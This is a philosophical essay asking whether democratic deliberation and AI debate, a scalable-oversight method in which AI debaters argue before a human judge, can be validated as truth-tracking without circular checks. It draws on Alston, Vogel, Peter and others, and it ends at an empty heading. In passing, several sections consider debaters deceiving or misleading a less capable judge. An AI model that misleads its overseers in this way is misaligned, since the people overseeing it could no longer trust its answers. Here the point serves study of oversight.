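# Can deliberation and AI debate be shown to track the truth? The problem of epistemic circularity

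## Deliberation, debate and what it means to track the truth

Political theorists use the term deliberation for a group talking a question over before deciding it, and many of them recommend it because they think it tends to lead to correct answers. Researchers in AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from doing harm, have proposed a similar procedure in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides which has won. Both recommendations depend on the claim that the procedure reliably leads to correct answers, and philosophers have long questioned how anyone could support such a claim. To find out how often a procedure is right, we seem to need correct answers to compare its results with. The comparison is circular if those answers come from the procedure itself, but if we can get them some other way, we may not need the procedure.

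### Group deliberation

Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, describe deliberation between people as weighing reasons together by arguing and trying to persuade one another. To count as a procedure (a fixed way of reaching one answer from several contributions), it also needs a rule for ending the discussion. The group can continue until everybody agrees, under a unanimity rule, or vote when the discussion is over, under majority rule. Early theorists of deliberation held unanimous agreement as their ideal and saw voting as a regrettable second best, but Estlund and Landemore report that influential members of the school have since come to accept voting.

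People value deliberation for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with reaching correct conclusions. Letting everyone speak shows respect and gives people a chance to air grievances and understand each other, even if the discussion ends in a false conclusion. Epistemic democrats also claim that deliberation makes a correct decision more likely. The usual phrase is that it "tracks the truth", meaning that it reliably gives correct answers because they are correct, and not by luck.

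Estlund and Landemore illustrate how this might work with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury decides whether a young man committed a murder. One juror produces a cheap knife he bought near the court, which is just like the supposedly unusual murder weapon. Another grew up in a slum and knows how people handle a switchblade, which casts doubt on an eyewitness's description. Then the jurors recall marks on the side of this witness's nose and work out that she normally wears glasses. They unanimously agree on "not guilty". No juror could have reached this verdict alone, because different jurors knew different relevant facts, and some of those facts meant little until somebody combined them. The jurors didn't have to be ideal reasoners to do this, and one of them wanted to leave for a baseball game. Deliberation of this kind is supposed to remove the bad evidence altogether, whereas in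 a vote without discussion, mistakes on one side may cancel mistakes on the other.

### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced AI debate to address a limit on training AI systems by human judgement. A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise a good one, and can therefore reward a robot for it. But an answer to a hard question may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also contain a flaw that needs pointing out. Continuing this exchange of criticisms produces a debate, with the person as judge. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which covers ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a more capable AI system. The difference in skill or knowledge between the debaters and the judge is called the capability gap.

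In its simplest form the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. (The two answers may coincide, but the interesting case is the one where they differ.)
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater has won.
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and each debater aims only to win.

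Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The AI system trains by playing many such games against itself. Afterwards, the developers can stop at the second rule and take the system's answer without holding a debate every time.

These rules don't refer to the correct answer, and the judge has no answer key obtained independently of the debate. Training pushes a debater to win by convincing the judge. Whether this also pushes it towards the truth depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim is true, a debater's best policy is to be honest, because an able opponent would expose dishonesty.

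"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when to stop, because a judge who stopped after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply rather than surveying everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. The hope is that strong opponents choose the line that decides the question, so that this one line is evidence about all the others.

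Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice who cannot assess a single move can still count the score at the end and see who won. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because winning at Go just means having the higher score, whereas a debater can win the human judge's verdict and still be wrong. They support their central claim with results from complexity theory about ideal debaters and idealised judges, and leave whether it holds for people as a question for experiment.

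Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent. The consultant may be arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge then has to notice this without help. If debate helps judges more than consultancy does, the opponent is presumably the reason.

### Correct answers, reliable procedures and grounds for trust

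The claim that a procedure tracks the truth runs together three matters that are worth keeping apart.

One question is whether a particular answer is correct. This requires a procedure-independent standard, something that makes the answer correct whether or not the procedure produced it. A raffle has no such standard, because the winning ticket is whichever one is drawn. A murder trial does have one, because the defendant either did or did not commit the murder before the jury met. In politics the matter is less clear, and some critics deny that there are correct answers about what justice requires. Anyone who says that deliberation tracks the truth has to assume that the questions at issue have correct answers that don't depend on the deliberation.

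Another question is whether the procedure is reliable. A jury that tossed a coin would sometimes reach the correct verdict without being reliable. In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston (1986) defines reliability as a source's tendency to produce true beliefs in the sorts of situation in which it normally operates. This tendency is different from the source's actual record, so a procedure can be reliable before anyone has used it, and one with a perfect record may merely have been lucky. The definition also ties reliability to a range of situations, so a procedure may be reliable for some questions and not for others.

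Whether anyone has grounds to believe that the procedure is reliable is a further question. A person can be justified in believing something without being justified in the further belief that she is justified. An earlier paper, Alston's *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, is largely about philosophers who confuse these two levels. Information about how reliable her sources are bears on the further belief, and she often lacks it. Similarly, a jury system could be highly reliable in a country where nobody had any evidence about its reliability.

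*12 Angry Men* is a good test of the distinction. Viewers come away convinced that the jurors got it right, but the film never shows who did the killing. Even if the jury only had to decide whether there was reasonable doubt, viewers think there plainly was because they have followed the same arguments as the jurors and found them persuasive. The film vividly shows how deliberation might reach the truth, but it provides no independent check that it did.

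One standing objection that Estlund and Landemore list against epistemic theories of democracy is that nobody could assess how well deliberation performs without separate access to the right answers, and that anyone with such access would not need the deliberation. The objection challenges the claim to know that deliberation is reliable. It does not imply that deliberation is unreliable or that any verdict is mistaken.

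### Circular track records

The simplest way to support a claim of reliability is a track-record argument: take a sample of a source's past answers, see what share were correct, and infer how reliable the source is in general. Alston tries this on sense perception. Suppose you look out of the kitchen window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. To add this belief to the record, I have to find out whether you were right, and the obvious way is to go to the window and look. If I do the same for a large, carefully chosen sample of beliefs and find that 97% are true, I conclude that sense perception is reliable.

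But I used my eyes to mark your answers. A camera pointed at the window would not help, because somebody has to look at the photographs, or at the output of a machine that reads them. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that ecologists could calculate that the goldfinch was there, as astronomers calculated Neptune's position before they had seen it. But the ecologists would have built their science on observations, and would need more observations to make the calculation. It doesn't help that we can use perception to predict events successfully, because we also use observation to check whether the predictions came true.

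This is epistemic circularity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines as defending the reliability of a source with premises that themselves rest on that source. It is easy to confuse with the more familiar fault of using the conclusion as a premise, as in "Perception is reliable, therefore perception is reliable", which Alston calls logical circularity. The track-record argument is not logically circular, because its premises all have the form "this person believed that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was", and none of them states that perception is reliable. We need the conclusion only when we defend the premises. If someone keeps asking why we should accept them, we eventually have to answer that we saw these things and that seeing is a reliable way to find out. A person who seriously doubted perception would therefore doubt every line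 of the record, and could not rationally come to trust perception by reading it.

We therefore cannot detect epistemic circularity by inspecting the argument alone, because it depends on how the person making the argument came to believe the premises. Alston traces it to our situation as human beings. Creatures with some other way of finding out about goldfinches could give the same argument without circularity.

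Perception is an awkward example because hardly anyone doubts it. Jonathan Vogel's (2000) example of a driver called Roxanne shows the fault in a more ordinary setting. Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate, and she has no other information about how much fuel is in the tank. In the version given in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013), the gauge reads "full" on the first day, so she believes that the tank is full. She also knows from looking at the dial that the gauge reads "full", so she notes that it was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and again notes that the gauge was right. After ten days she has recorded no errors and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

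In Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, Roxanne's conclusion that the gauge is reliable is true, but she has no justification for believing or denying it. Justification is all she lacks, and it is hard to accept that ten days of reading the dial have given her any. No reading could have counted against the gauge, because she took each one as her information about the tank. A needle stuck at "full" would have produced the same perfect record. Like the track-record argument for perception, her argument does not use its conclusion as a premise.

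Philosophers call what Roxanne does bootstrapping. Barnett distinguishes it from the cruder move of asking a source whether it is reliable and believing the answer. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarked that it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. An honest man and a liar would both say yes. Bootstrapping is harder to spot because it looks like an experiment, with repeated trials and a final score.

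Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to rely on the source itself. Perception is plausibly basic, but Roxanne's fuel gauge is not, because she could check it by dipping a stick into the tank. When someone offers a track record for deliberation or debate, much therefore depends on whether anyone can check the answers independently of the method being tested.

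### The problem of the criterion

Roxanne's case suggests the rule that we should not rely on a source until we have established that it is reliable. This sensible-sounding rule leads to a much older difficulty, the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and gives its old name, the "wheel". Roderick Chisholm's modern statement, which Sider quotes in the teaching handout *Chisholm*, is framed in terms of procedures. To tell true appearances from false ones, we need a procedure. To know that the procedure is good, we have to know that it sorts them correctly. But we cannot know that unless we already know which appearances are true.

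The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the problem to two assumptions, which in slightly different words are these:

1. Nobody can know that an answer from a source is correct without first knowing that the source is reliable.
2. Nobody can know that a source is reliable without first knowing that some of its answers are correct.

Each assumption looks reasonable on its own. The first is the rule that Roxanne broke, and the second says that claims of reliability need a record behind them. Together they rule out any knowledge of reliability, because each kind of knowledge has to come before the other. The second assumption allows us to check the first source's answers against a second source, but the first assumption requires us to check the second source before using it, which takes a third. Because the number of sources is finite, the checking eventually becomes circular, with one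 source used to check another that was needed to check it.

Most replies give up one of the assumptions, but each creates a problem. If we give up the first, people may learn from a source before they know that it is reliable, but then it is hard to say why Roxanne's ten days should not count. If we give up the second, we have to explain how someone could know that a source is reliable without any record of its successes.

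### Checking debates against debates

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that AI debate is reliable on questions that none of its staff can answer. It holds a debate on each of a thousand such questions and records the verdicts. It then debates each question again, with new debaters and a new judge, and treats the second verdict as the correct answer. The two verdicts agree on 950 questions, so the laboratory reports that debate is 95% accurate.

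Each line of this record lists the answer a debate favoured and marks it as correct, but the laboratory believes it is correct only because a debate supported it. The laboratory has used debates to check debates, much as I used my eyesight to check yours. This test is a little better than Roxanne's because it could have failed. If the verdicts had often disagreed, many of them would have to be wrong, since two incompatible answers cannot both be correct. But agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because an argument that misleads one judge may well mislead the next, and their verdicts will then match and both be false.

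The laboratory could easily have made its test circular without noticing. It might have scored the verdicts against the opinions of experts who had formed those opinions by listening to debates, or used an AI judge trained on earlier verdicts. Using a second panel of citizens to confirm the conclusions of a first is circular in much the same way. The problem does not arise for questions with a published answer, because anyone can look the answer up. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions where the debaters know more than the judge and the judge cannot check the answer directly.

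## The argument that these procedures cannot be validated

A laboratory could avoid the circle of checking debates against other debates by paying specialists to work out the answers, but then it might as well ask the specialists in the first place. Put together, the two difficulties make an argument that applies to any procedure meant to find answers we don't already have:

1. To show that a procedure tracks the truth on some questions, someone has to compare its answers with correct ones.
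2. The correct answers come either from the procedure or from somewhere else.
3. If they come from the procedure, the comparison is circular.
4. If they come from somewhere else, nobody needs the procedure for those questions.

The conclusion is that nobody can show a procedure to track the truth on the questions for which people need it.

In *Does this democracy work?*, Williams (2025) calls the circular half of the argument "the fundamental problem of evaluation". It is the problem of the criterion applied to elections and the decisions they produce. The other half, premise 4, has a separate history in democratic theory.

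### Kelsen's remark and Peter's dilemma

In 1955 the jurist Hans Kelsen rejected the widely held view that democracy rests on the belief that there is a common good and that citizens can discover it. He wrote of this view, "If it were correct, democracy would not be possible."

Kelsen's own reasons were sceptical. As *Hans Kelsen on the definition of democracy* reconstructs them, any valid argument that something is good needs a premise about what ought to be. If we keep asking what justifies that premise, we eventually reach one that nobody has argued for, and Kelsen thought no such premise was self-evident. A person's starting premise depends on her emotional dispositions and other features of her personality. Kelsen therefore defined democracy as government by the people, without adding "for the people". Anyone can check whether citizens elected their representatives, but every government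 claims to serve the people's good, and he thought nobody could establish whether it does.

Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, responds to the same remark by asking what would follow if somebody did know the correct decision. In Peter's example, a town is considering a new bridge, and the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer, who has the expertise to assess this, concludes that it would be. Asking the townspeople to vote on its stability would be redundant, perhaps even crazy. The engineer has what Peter calls epistemic authority, the right to make claims that give other people sufficient reason to believe them.

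Peter uses the case against theorists who hold that a democratic decision is legitimate if it is correct. To apply this standard, someone must know which decisions are correct without relying on the vote. If we follow whoever knows this, the decision isn't democratic. If we vote anyway, we must have a reason other than getting the right answer, such as treating citizens as equals. Peter calls this the authority dilemma. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* reports a similar complaint, familiar to democratic theorists, that any reason for wanting politics to reach correct answers is also a reason to hand power to a wise minority.

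The authority dilemma is about who has the right to decide, whereas premise 4 is about evidence. The engineer knows about the very bridge that the town has to decide on, but evidence that a procedure is reliable can come from other cases, most of them in the past. A historian might know that a parliament handled eight of the last ten banking crises well, yet have no idea what it should do about the next one. Her knowledge would help to validate the parliament's procedure without making the parliament redundant.

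### Testing for the best procedure

Democrats can try to escape the dilemma by making a claim about procedures instead of individual decisions. David Estlund's version requires only that democracy be better than random and the best procedure, or close to it, and that this case for it be acceptable to all qualified points of view. A decision can then be wrong and still be legitimate.

Peter thinks that this moves the difficulty to the question of which procedure is best. If "best" just means the procedure that all qualified people accept, then procedure-independent truth no longer plays any part. If it means the procedure that finds the truth most often, someone must be able to tell which procedure that is, which again seems to require knowing the correct answers. She notes that Gerald Gaus had made similar points. In *On seeking the truth (whatever that is) through democracy*, Gaus (2011)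 examines the claim that democracy is the best truth-finding strategy among the generally acceptable ones. One issue he raises is "the test by which we know whether democracy is best". He concludes that Estlund offers suggestive considerations but no convincing case.

To show that democracy is the best procedure, we would need more than a record of its successes. We would also need to know how alternatives, such as a panel of experts, would have done on the same questions. Even the weaker claim that democracy does better than random is hard to support. One well-known theorem about majority voting requires the average voter to be right more than half the time. Estlund wrote in 1993 that voters might well meet this threshold, but that "it seems impossible to establish publicly without independent access to the truth".

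Williams points out that advocates of government by experts also need some way to evaluate political competence, so the argument gives them no advantage over democrats. For example, someone who proposes replacing a parliament with a council of economists must give evidence that the economists would choose correctly, and premises 1 to 4 apply to the council as well.

### Disagreement about what counts as correct

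Even a complete record of past decisions is of little use for validating a procedure if people cannot agree on which decisions were right. Ingham (2013), in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, examines epistemic democrats' hope of showing that democratic institutions tend to produce reasonable outcomes without assuming any controversial view of what the outcomes should be. They take scientific research as their model, since a good justification of a research design does not presuppose the hypothesis that the research will test. Ingham asks whether this hope is realistic if disagreement about laws and policies is permanent and limits how we may justify democratic procedures. He accepts that a procedure could tend to produce outcomes with some desirable property, but doubts that people will ever agree on what the property is.

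In a medical trial, researchers can defend assigning patients to treatments at random without assuming that the new drug works, but they need to agree on what counts as recovery, or they will learn nothing from the trial. In politics, people disagree about what counts as success. Two citizens might agree on all the effects of the same ten past laws, yet one might judge seven of them good and the other might judge three good.

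Appointing another body to judge whether a procedure's answers are correct raises the question of whether that body is reliable. Suppose that a citizens' assembly recommends a cap on rents, and the city asks a commission to rule on whether the recommendation is right. If the commissioners also talk the matter over and vote, we need to know whether such commissions are reliable. A second commission could review the first, but we would have the same question about the second. The reviews can stop at a body whose rulings everyone accepts, but then they stop because people agree, which does not show that the rulings are correct.

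Williams finds a short version of this regress in John Dryzek and Christian List's suggestion that deliberation can bring about the conditions under which voting gives good results. He replies that we then need to know whether the deliberation was any good. His example is the "Trojan horse", a self-interested proposal that its promoters present as a matter of justice. Good deliberation exposes Trojan horses, but a group that has missed one may be just as satisfied with its discussion as a group that had none to find.

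The capability gap makes the regress worse in AI debate. If the judge's verdicts are in doubt, a laboratory can refer them to a better-qualified person, and then to a panel of the best specialists it can find. But if the debaters know more than anyone on the panel, no better-qualified person is available to review the panel's work. The laboratory could have another AI system review it, but would then have to show that this system is reliable on questions that none of its staff can answer.

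### Why the answers may be missing

How serious the argument is depends on why we lack the correct answers. We may never be able to get them, they may be available but disputed, or we may be able to get them only with great effort or after a delay.

If people can only get the answers through the procedure, there is no outside check on it. Kelsen went further, holding that there is no way to know what is good. Moral questions are the most plausible examples of ones we can't answer independently. No instrument could measure whether a system of inheritance is just, and waiting fifty years would not settle it. Showing that a procedure does well on factual questions doesn't make up for this, since, as Williams observes, experts who agree on all the facts frequently differ in their values. But not every moral answer is out of reach. Most people are confident that slavery is wrong, and not because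 some assembly voted for that view. On many moral questions, people do have answers, but they dispute them.

Policy questions usually belong in the disputed category, for two reasons that Gerlsbeck (2013) separates in *Experimental Democracy*. We are often unsure how to bring about good outcomes, and we often disagree about which outcomes are good. Peter gives the example of a new minimum wage. You and I have read the same data and expert arguments. You conclude that the policy will significantly increase unemployment, and I conclude that it won't. The experts disagree too, and nobody can show that anyone else has made an obvious mistake. If the government goes ahead, the employment figures will help us judge who was right, although people will still argue about what would have happened without the policy. But we can't learn from them how much unemployment would be acceptable in return for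 better pay.

William Berger and Adam Sales tried to avoid such disputes by using a measure that nearly everyone cares about. As Williams describes it, their study applied a statistical model to survey data on American presidential elections since 1980 and found that voters chose the candidate who was better for economic growth more often than not. According to the model, at least five elections would have had a different popular-vote winner if voters had assessed economic progress at random. This is an outside check, because economists measure growth without considering who won the election. But it shows only that voters are good at picking the better candidate for growth. Williams objects that this candidate is sometimes the wrong choice because other matters are more important, and may sometimes be the right choice for reasons unrelated to growth. The study therefore supports a narrower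 claim than the one epistemic democrats want to make.

Most of the hard technical questions people would like to give to AI systems have answers that are expensive or slow to obtain. Whether a program has a certain security flaw, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but a team of engineers might need six months to find out, or the owners might learn the answer when someone breaks in. The argument is weakest for questions like these, though not for all of them. Some answers would arrive too late to be useful, such as whether an AI system would cause a disaster in circumstances that nobody can safely recreate. Other questions may be answerable only through reasoning that is too difficult for any person to follow. The debaters might then know the answer, but this would not help the people who need it, because they would have to take the debaters' word for it.

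### Which premises hold up

Premise 4 is the easiest to attack. It is true of the questions in the comparison, since anyone who has looked up an answer doesn't need a debate to find it. But the argument's conclusion is about all the questions for which people need the procedure, and it follows only if a test must cover every question. Tests don't have to do that. A driving examiner, for example, watches one drive and judges from it whether the candidate can drive safely on others.

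Suppose that Peter's town has a thousand old footbridges, and that the engineer only has time to inspect fifty. A panel of residents with a checklist gives a verdict on all of them. If the engineer picks her fifty at random and agrees with the panel on forty-eight, the town has good reason to trust the panel on the rest. The engineer is indispensable here, and so is the panel. Outside access that is partial or expensive can therefore validate a procedure that people go on to use more widely, provided that the questions in the sample are like the others. (With AI debate this proviso is a serious one, because the questions whose answers we can afford to check are likely to be easier than the rest.)

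Premise 4 also assumes that the outside source is good enough to replace the procedure. The history of the thermometer, which Williams takes from the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, is a counterexample. People first judged temperature by touch. They noticed that fluids expand as things feel hotter, and built instruments that showed the expansion. They later made a numerical scale by treating the boiling point of water as fixed, found that it varied more than they had thought, and used the temperature of steam instead. Touch is much less accurate than a thermometer, but it is good enough to tell hot water from cold, and an instrument that got this wrong would have been useless. A rough standard can therefore expose gross errors in a more precise procedure. Williams warns that political judgements involve many more variables than temperature, as well as disputes about values.

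Another reply to premise 4 is that the public may be unable to tell who has the correct answers. *Estlund on Epistocracy* attributes such a reply to Estlund, who argues that qualified people cannot agree on who the knowers are, and that nobody has to submit to rule by experts whose status they can reasonably dispute. This is a good reason to keep voting even if some experts are right. But it doesn't help to validate voting, because people who cannot agree on who the experts are will not agree on an answer key written by them.

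Premise 1 is not always true, although it sounds like common sense. If we answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin, we can expect to be right half the time, and we know this without knowing any of the answers. A coin doesn't track the truth, but the example shows that we can sometimes work out how often a procedure will be right from how it works. Estlund describes arguments of this type as showing that a process tends to find the truth, whatever the truth is.

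Such arguments have conditions, and someone has to establish that a real procedure meets them. Williams gives the example of the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union. The campaign included misleading claims about the cost of membership, which is a reason to doubt the procedure. But we don't know whether these claims changed the result, and they might even have led mistaken voters to the correct choice by accident. Williams concludes that we cannot evaluate the votes and arguments precisely enough without knowing which outcome was right. This is persuasive for a referendum, but it doesn't follow for every procedure. For example, we can confirm that a coin is fair by tossing it a few thousand times, without using it to answer any question.

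Premises 2 and 3 are harder to dispute. Premise 2 is close to a tautology, although it leaves out cases where answers come partly from the procedure and partly from elsewhere, as when an expert has done her own research but has also listened to the debates. Premise 3 relies on the earlier conclusion that a circular record cannot rationally persuade someone who doubts the source. Some philosophers reply that a circular argument may have other uses.

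One could also try to strengthen the argument by claiming that political questions have no correct answers, because people never stop disagreeing about them. The philosopher Jason Brennan rejects this inference in *Bad Arguments for Democracy #2*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He argues that disagreement about facts and principles of justice does not show that there is no external standard for judging political outcomes. He imagines a fair referendum in which 85% of voters decide that the mathematician Alan Turing has no right to have consensual sex with another man, and holds that Turing would still have that right. Brennan also finds the opposing position inconsistent, because it accepts objective standards for how we should settle disagreements but denies that there are any for what we should decide. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* makes a related point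 against general moral scepticism, which would also imply that there is no answer to whether any society ought to be democratic.

Brennan is right that disagreement alone does not show that a standard is missing. But his reply is of limited help with validation, because people can be sure that a moral question has a correct answer and still be unable to agree on what it is. If half the population rejects an answer key, a procedure's agreement with that key will not convince them that the procedure is reliable.

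The main replies to the argument deny different premises. Philosophers who defend some forms of circular support deny premise 3, but premise 1 has more opponents. Estlund and Peter both look for standards that a procedure can meet without anyone knowing the correct answers, and Peter's own proposal values deliberation partly for how the participants respond to each other. Theorems about voting and proofs about AI debate don't need an answer key either, because they derive reliability from assumptions about the voters or the judge. Tests for inconsistent verdicts also work without one, as would an account of how a less capable judge could recognise the better argument. Experimenters who stage debates on questions with known answers accept premise 1 but reject what the argument infers from premise 4. They don't need debate to answer those questions, but they hope to learn how well it would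 work on others.

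## Whether circular support can justify trust in a procedure

Several philosophers think the argument against validation is too strict in dismissing circular records. Nobody can argue that eyesight or memory is reliable without using eyesight or memory somewhere, yet few people conclude that we have no idea whether they are reliable. If we accept circular support for eyesight, we need a reason to reject it when a laboratory checks debates against other debates, or when a city asks one citizens' assembly to confirm the findings of another.

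### When the source is in fact reliable

Alston named epistemic circularity and wrote its best-known defence. He thinks that a person who seems to see a tree, and has no strong reason to distrust her eyes, is justified in believing that there is a tree. She relies on her eyes in practice, but doesn't first need grounds for thinking them reliable. She can therefore use her justified beliefs about trees and goldfinches to justify the conclusion that her eyes are reliable, for which she had no grounds before.

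Alston supports this with a regress argument. If seeing the tree is not enough, and she also needs a justified belief that such experiences are usually accurate, then by the same reasoning the experience and that belief together are not enough either. She would need another justified belief about how often that combination is accurate, and so on. At some point a condition has to suffice without a further belief about it, and he asks why the experience alone can't be that condition.

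His position is a form of externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by a fact the believer has no way of detecting. In the most common version, reliabilism, a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. Applied to the laboratory, this means the staff are justified in accepting the verdicts, and in concluding from them that debate is reliable, if and only if debate is reliable. They could have the same 950 matching verdicts whether or not it is.

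In a 1993 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston admits that we can say just as well of crystal-ball gazing that if it is reliable, its record can show that it is. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to separate the sources they can trust from the rest, and this reply gives them "a stone instead of bread". Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, quote a blunter version from his later work: "Epistemically circular arguments will not make that discrimination." The laboratory can therefore tell an undecided customer only that debate's record justifies trust in debate if debate is reliable, and a crystal-gazer can make the same claim about crystal-ball gazing.

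In *Against epistemic circularity* (2011), Patrick Bondy argues that Alston should have gone further. If we can't tell a good argument of this kind from a bad one, he says, it gives us no reason to believe its conclusion. He compares it to sniffing the milk when you have a heavy cold. The milk doesn't smell sour, but it wouldn't smell sour to you if it had gone off, so you have learned nothing about it. Bondy adds that reliabilists should agree with him. People can use a source's own answers to certify any source, good or bad, so the habit of doing so is itself an unreliable process. (This depends on how broadly we describe the habit. "Using eyesight to assess eyesight" describes a narrower process, which doesn't include the crystal ball.)

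Kevin Delaplante and David Alexander reply, in a commentary on the paper, that Bondy's standard would rule out far too much. Our experience would be the same if a demon were deceiving our senses, so the standard would leave us no reason to believe them. They also accuse him of assuming what externalists deny, that a justified person must be able to tell her good reasoning from someone else's bad reasoning. Their reply defends perception well, but it is a weaker defense of a record of debates. We can doubt the record just by supposing that a judge fell for a clever bad argument, which is an ordinary event that people can investigate.

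### Knowledge that comes too easily

Richard Fumerton thought it was obvious that nobody can use perception to justify the reliability of perception. He called the attempt "blatant, indeed pathetic" circularity and took it as a reason to reject externalism. Vogel devised the fuel-gauge case as an objection to reliabilism, which seems to imply that Roxanne has knowledge, since every step she takes is reliable.

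Stewart Cohen showed that the trouble affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give a person knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable, including theories that make knowledge a matter of having good evidence. He called it the problem of easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) retells Cohen's example of a father shopping for a red table. His son worries that the table may be white with red lights shining on it. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it isn't white with red lights shining on it. Each step seems fine, but he has dismissed his son's worry without looking for the lights.

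A reader who worries that a debate judge was misled could reason like the father. She believes that a certain drug is safe because the judge decided that it is. She then infers from the drug's safety that the judge wasn't misled on this occasion. She has ruled out the error that worried her by trusting the verdict that might contain it.

Wright (2011), in *Frictional Coherentism*, sets out a dilemma between easy knowledge and the problem of the criterion. We face the problem of the criterion if we require people to know that a source is reliable before it can give them knowledge, and easy knowledge if we don't. James Van Cleve accepts easy knowledge because he thinks the only alternative is to know nothing.

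Van Cleve's choice may be the right one for perception, but nobody faces it with AI debate. A hospital that waits for independent evidence before trusting debates still has its doctors, laboratories and journals, and a city can do without citizens' assemblies. The main reason for leniency towards eyesight is that we would otherwise have no knowledge at all, and that reason doesn't apply to a new procedure.

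### What is wrong with asking a source about itself

Barnett places Roxanne's mistake earlier than most others do. Suppose that she is justified in believing each reading. A gauge that gives one of five possible readings at random has about one chance in ten million of being right ten days in a row. Someone justified in believing that Roxanne's gauge was right on all ten days could hardly remain undecided about whether it is reliable. Barnett concludes that she was never justified in believing the readings, because a person needs grounds for thinking an outside source reliable before she believes what it tells her.

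He gives the same explanation of what is wrong with self-verification, his term for asking a source whether it is reliable. It is a mistake to believe an unchecked source on any subject, including its own reliability. He illustrates this with a stranger who is either always right or guessing, two possibilities you consider equally likely. The chance that the stranger correctly answers an ordinary yes-or-no question is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If you ask whether he is always right, an infallible stranger will certainly say yes and a guesser will say yes half the time, so a yes raises the probability that he is infallible from ½ to ⅔. His answer is therefore some evidence, but it is less credible than his answers on other subjects, because a guesser's mistakes about himself are always in his own favour.

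Even this small gain disappears if the stranger might be someone who is always wrong. Asked whether he is always right, he too will say yes. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, his answer changes the probabilities as follows:

| The stranger is | Probability before he answers | Chance that he says "yes" | Probability after he says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 1/3 | 1 | 2/5 |
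| guessing | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| always wrong | 1/3 | 1 | 2/5 |

You have learned only that he is probably not guessing, and the chance that his next answer is correct is still ½.

We could likewise have two AI systems debate whether AI debate is reliable. If the judge decides that it is, this counts slightly against the suggestion that judges choose at random. But we would expect the same verdict from a procedure that usually favours the wrong side, so the verdict doesn't help us rule that out.

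Barnett suggests that people may use their own eyes and reasoning without first having grounds for trusting them, and is stricter only about outside sources. A debate or an assembly is plainly an outside source for a member of the public who reads only the verdict. A participant's position is mixed, because she assessed some of the reasoning herself but took many facts on other people's word. As the capability gap between debaters and judge widens in AI debate, the judge must take more on the debaters' word, so Barnett's stricter rule applies to more of what she believes.

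### Coherence and entitlement

Ernest Sosa tries to keep both the lenient view and the demand for knowledge of reliability by assigning them to different levels of knowledge. He defines animal knowledge as true belief from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's sources that includes their reliability. We can use animal knowledge to build a track record for our sources, and once that record completes our view of them, we have reflective knowledge too.

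Van Cleve objects that appealing to coherence doesn't change the reasoning. Roxanne would take the same steps in the same order, and the only difference is that she would gain her knowledge all at once at the end. He and Cohen make a similar complaint about Sosa's two levels of knowledge. *Reflective knowledge and epistemic circularity* argues that, on at least one interpretation, Sosa's work doesn't fully answer the problem of easy knowledge unless someone can prove that this kind of circularity isn't vicious.

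On Sosa's view, a city could claim reflective knowledge that its assembly is reliable if the assembly's findings fit together and the city had a convincing account of why its discussions go well. But it would have this knowledge only if the assembly really were reliable. An assembly whose members shared a prejudice could produce findings that fit together equally well, along with a flattering explanation of its success.

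Another approach is to deny that we need evidence to trust our basic sources. Wittgenstein compared some of our assumptions to hinges, which have to stay put if the door is to turn. Crispin Wright develops this idea into what he calls entitlement, a default right to take it for granted that perception is reliable. He argues that refusing to take anything for granted would lead to "cognitive paralysis" rather than greater rigour. Duncan Pritchard objects that this gives us only a practical reason to assume that our senses are reliable, which a sceptic can accept, and no reason to think that they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that entitlement doesn't get rid of circular records, because once we are entitled to trust perception, nothing in Wright's account seems to stop us from using it to collect evidence in its own favour.

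Entitlement is a poor fit for AI debate, because an organisation that stops holding debates can still function. Alston once gave a similar defence, which he later dropped, for practices so deeply rooted that we could give them up only with extreme difficulty. Talking things over with other people may well be such a practice, but neither a particular assembly, with its chosen speakers and voting rule, nor AI debate, a training method from 2018, is that deeply rooted.

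### Whether the record would have looked the same

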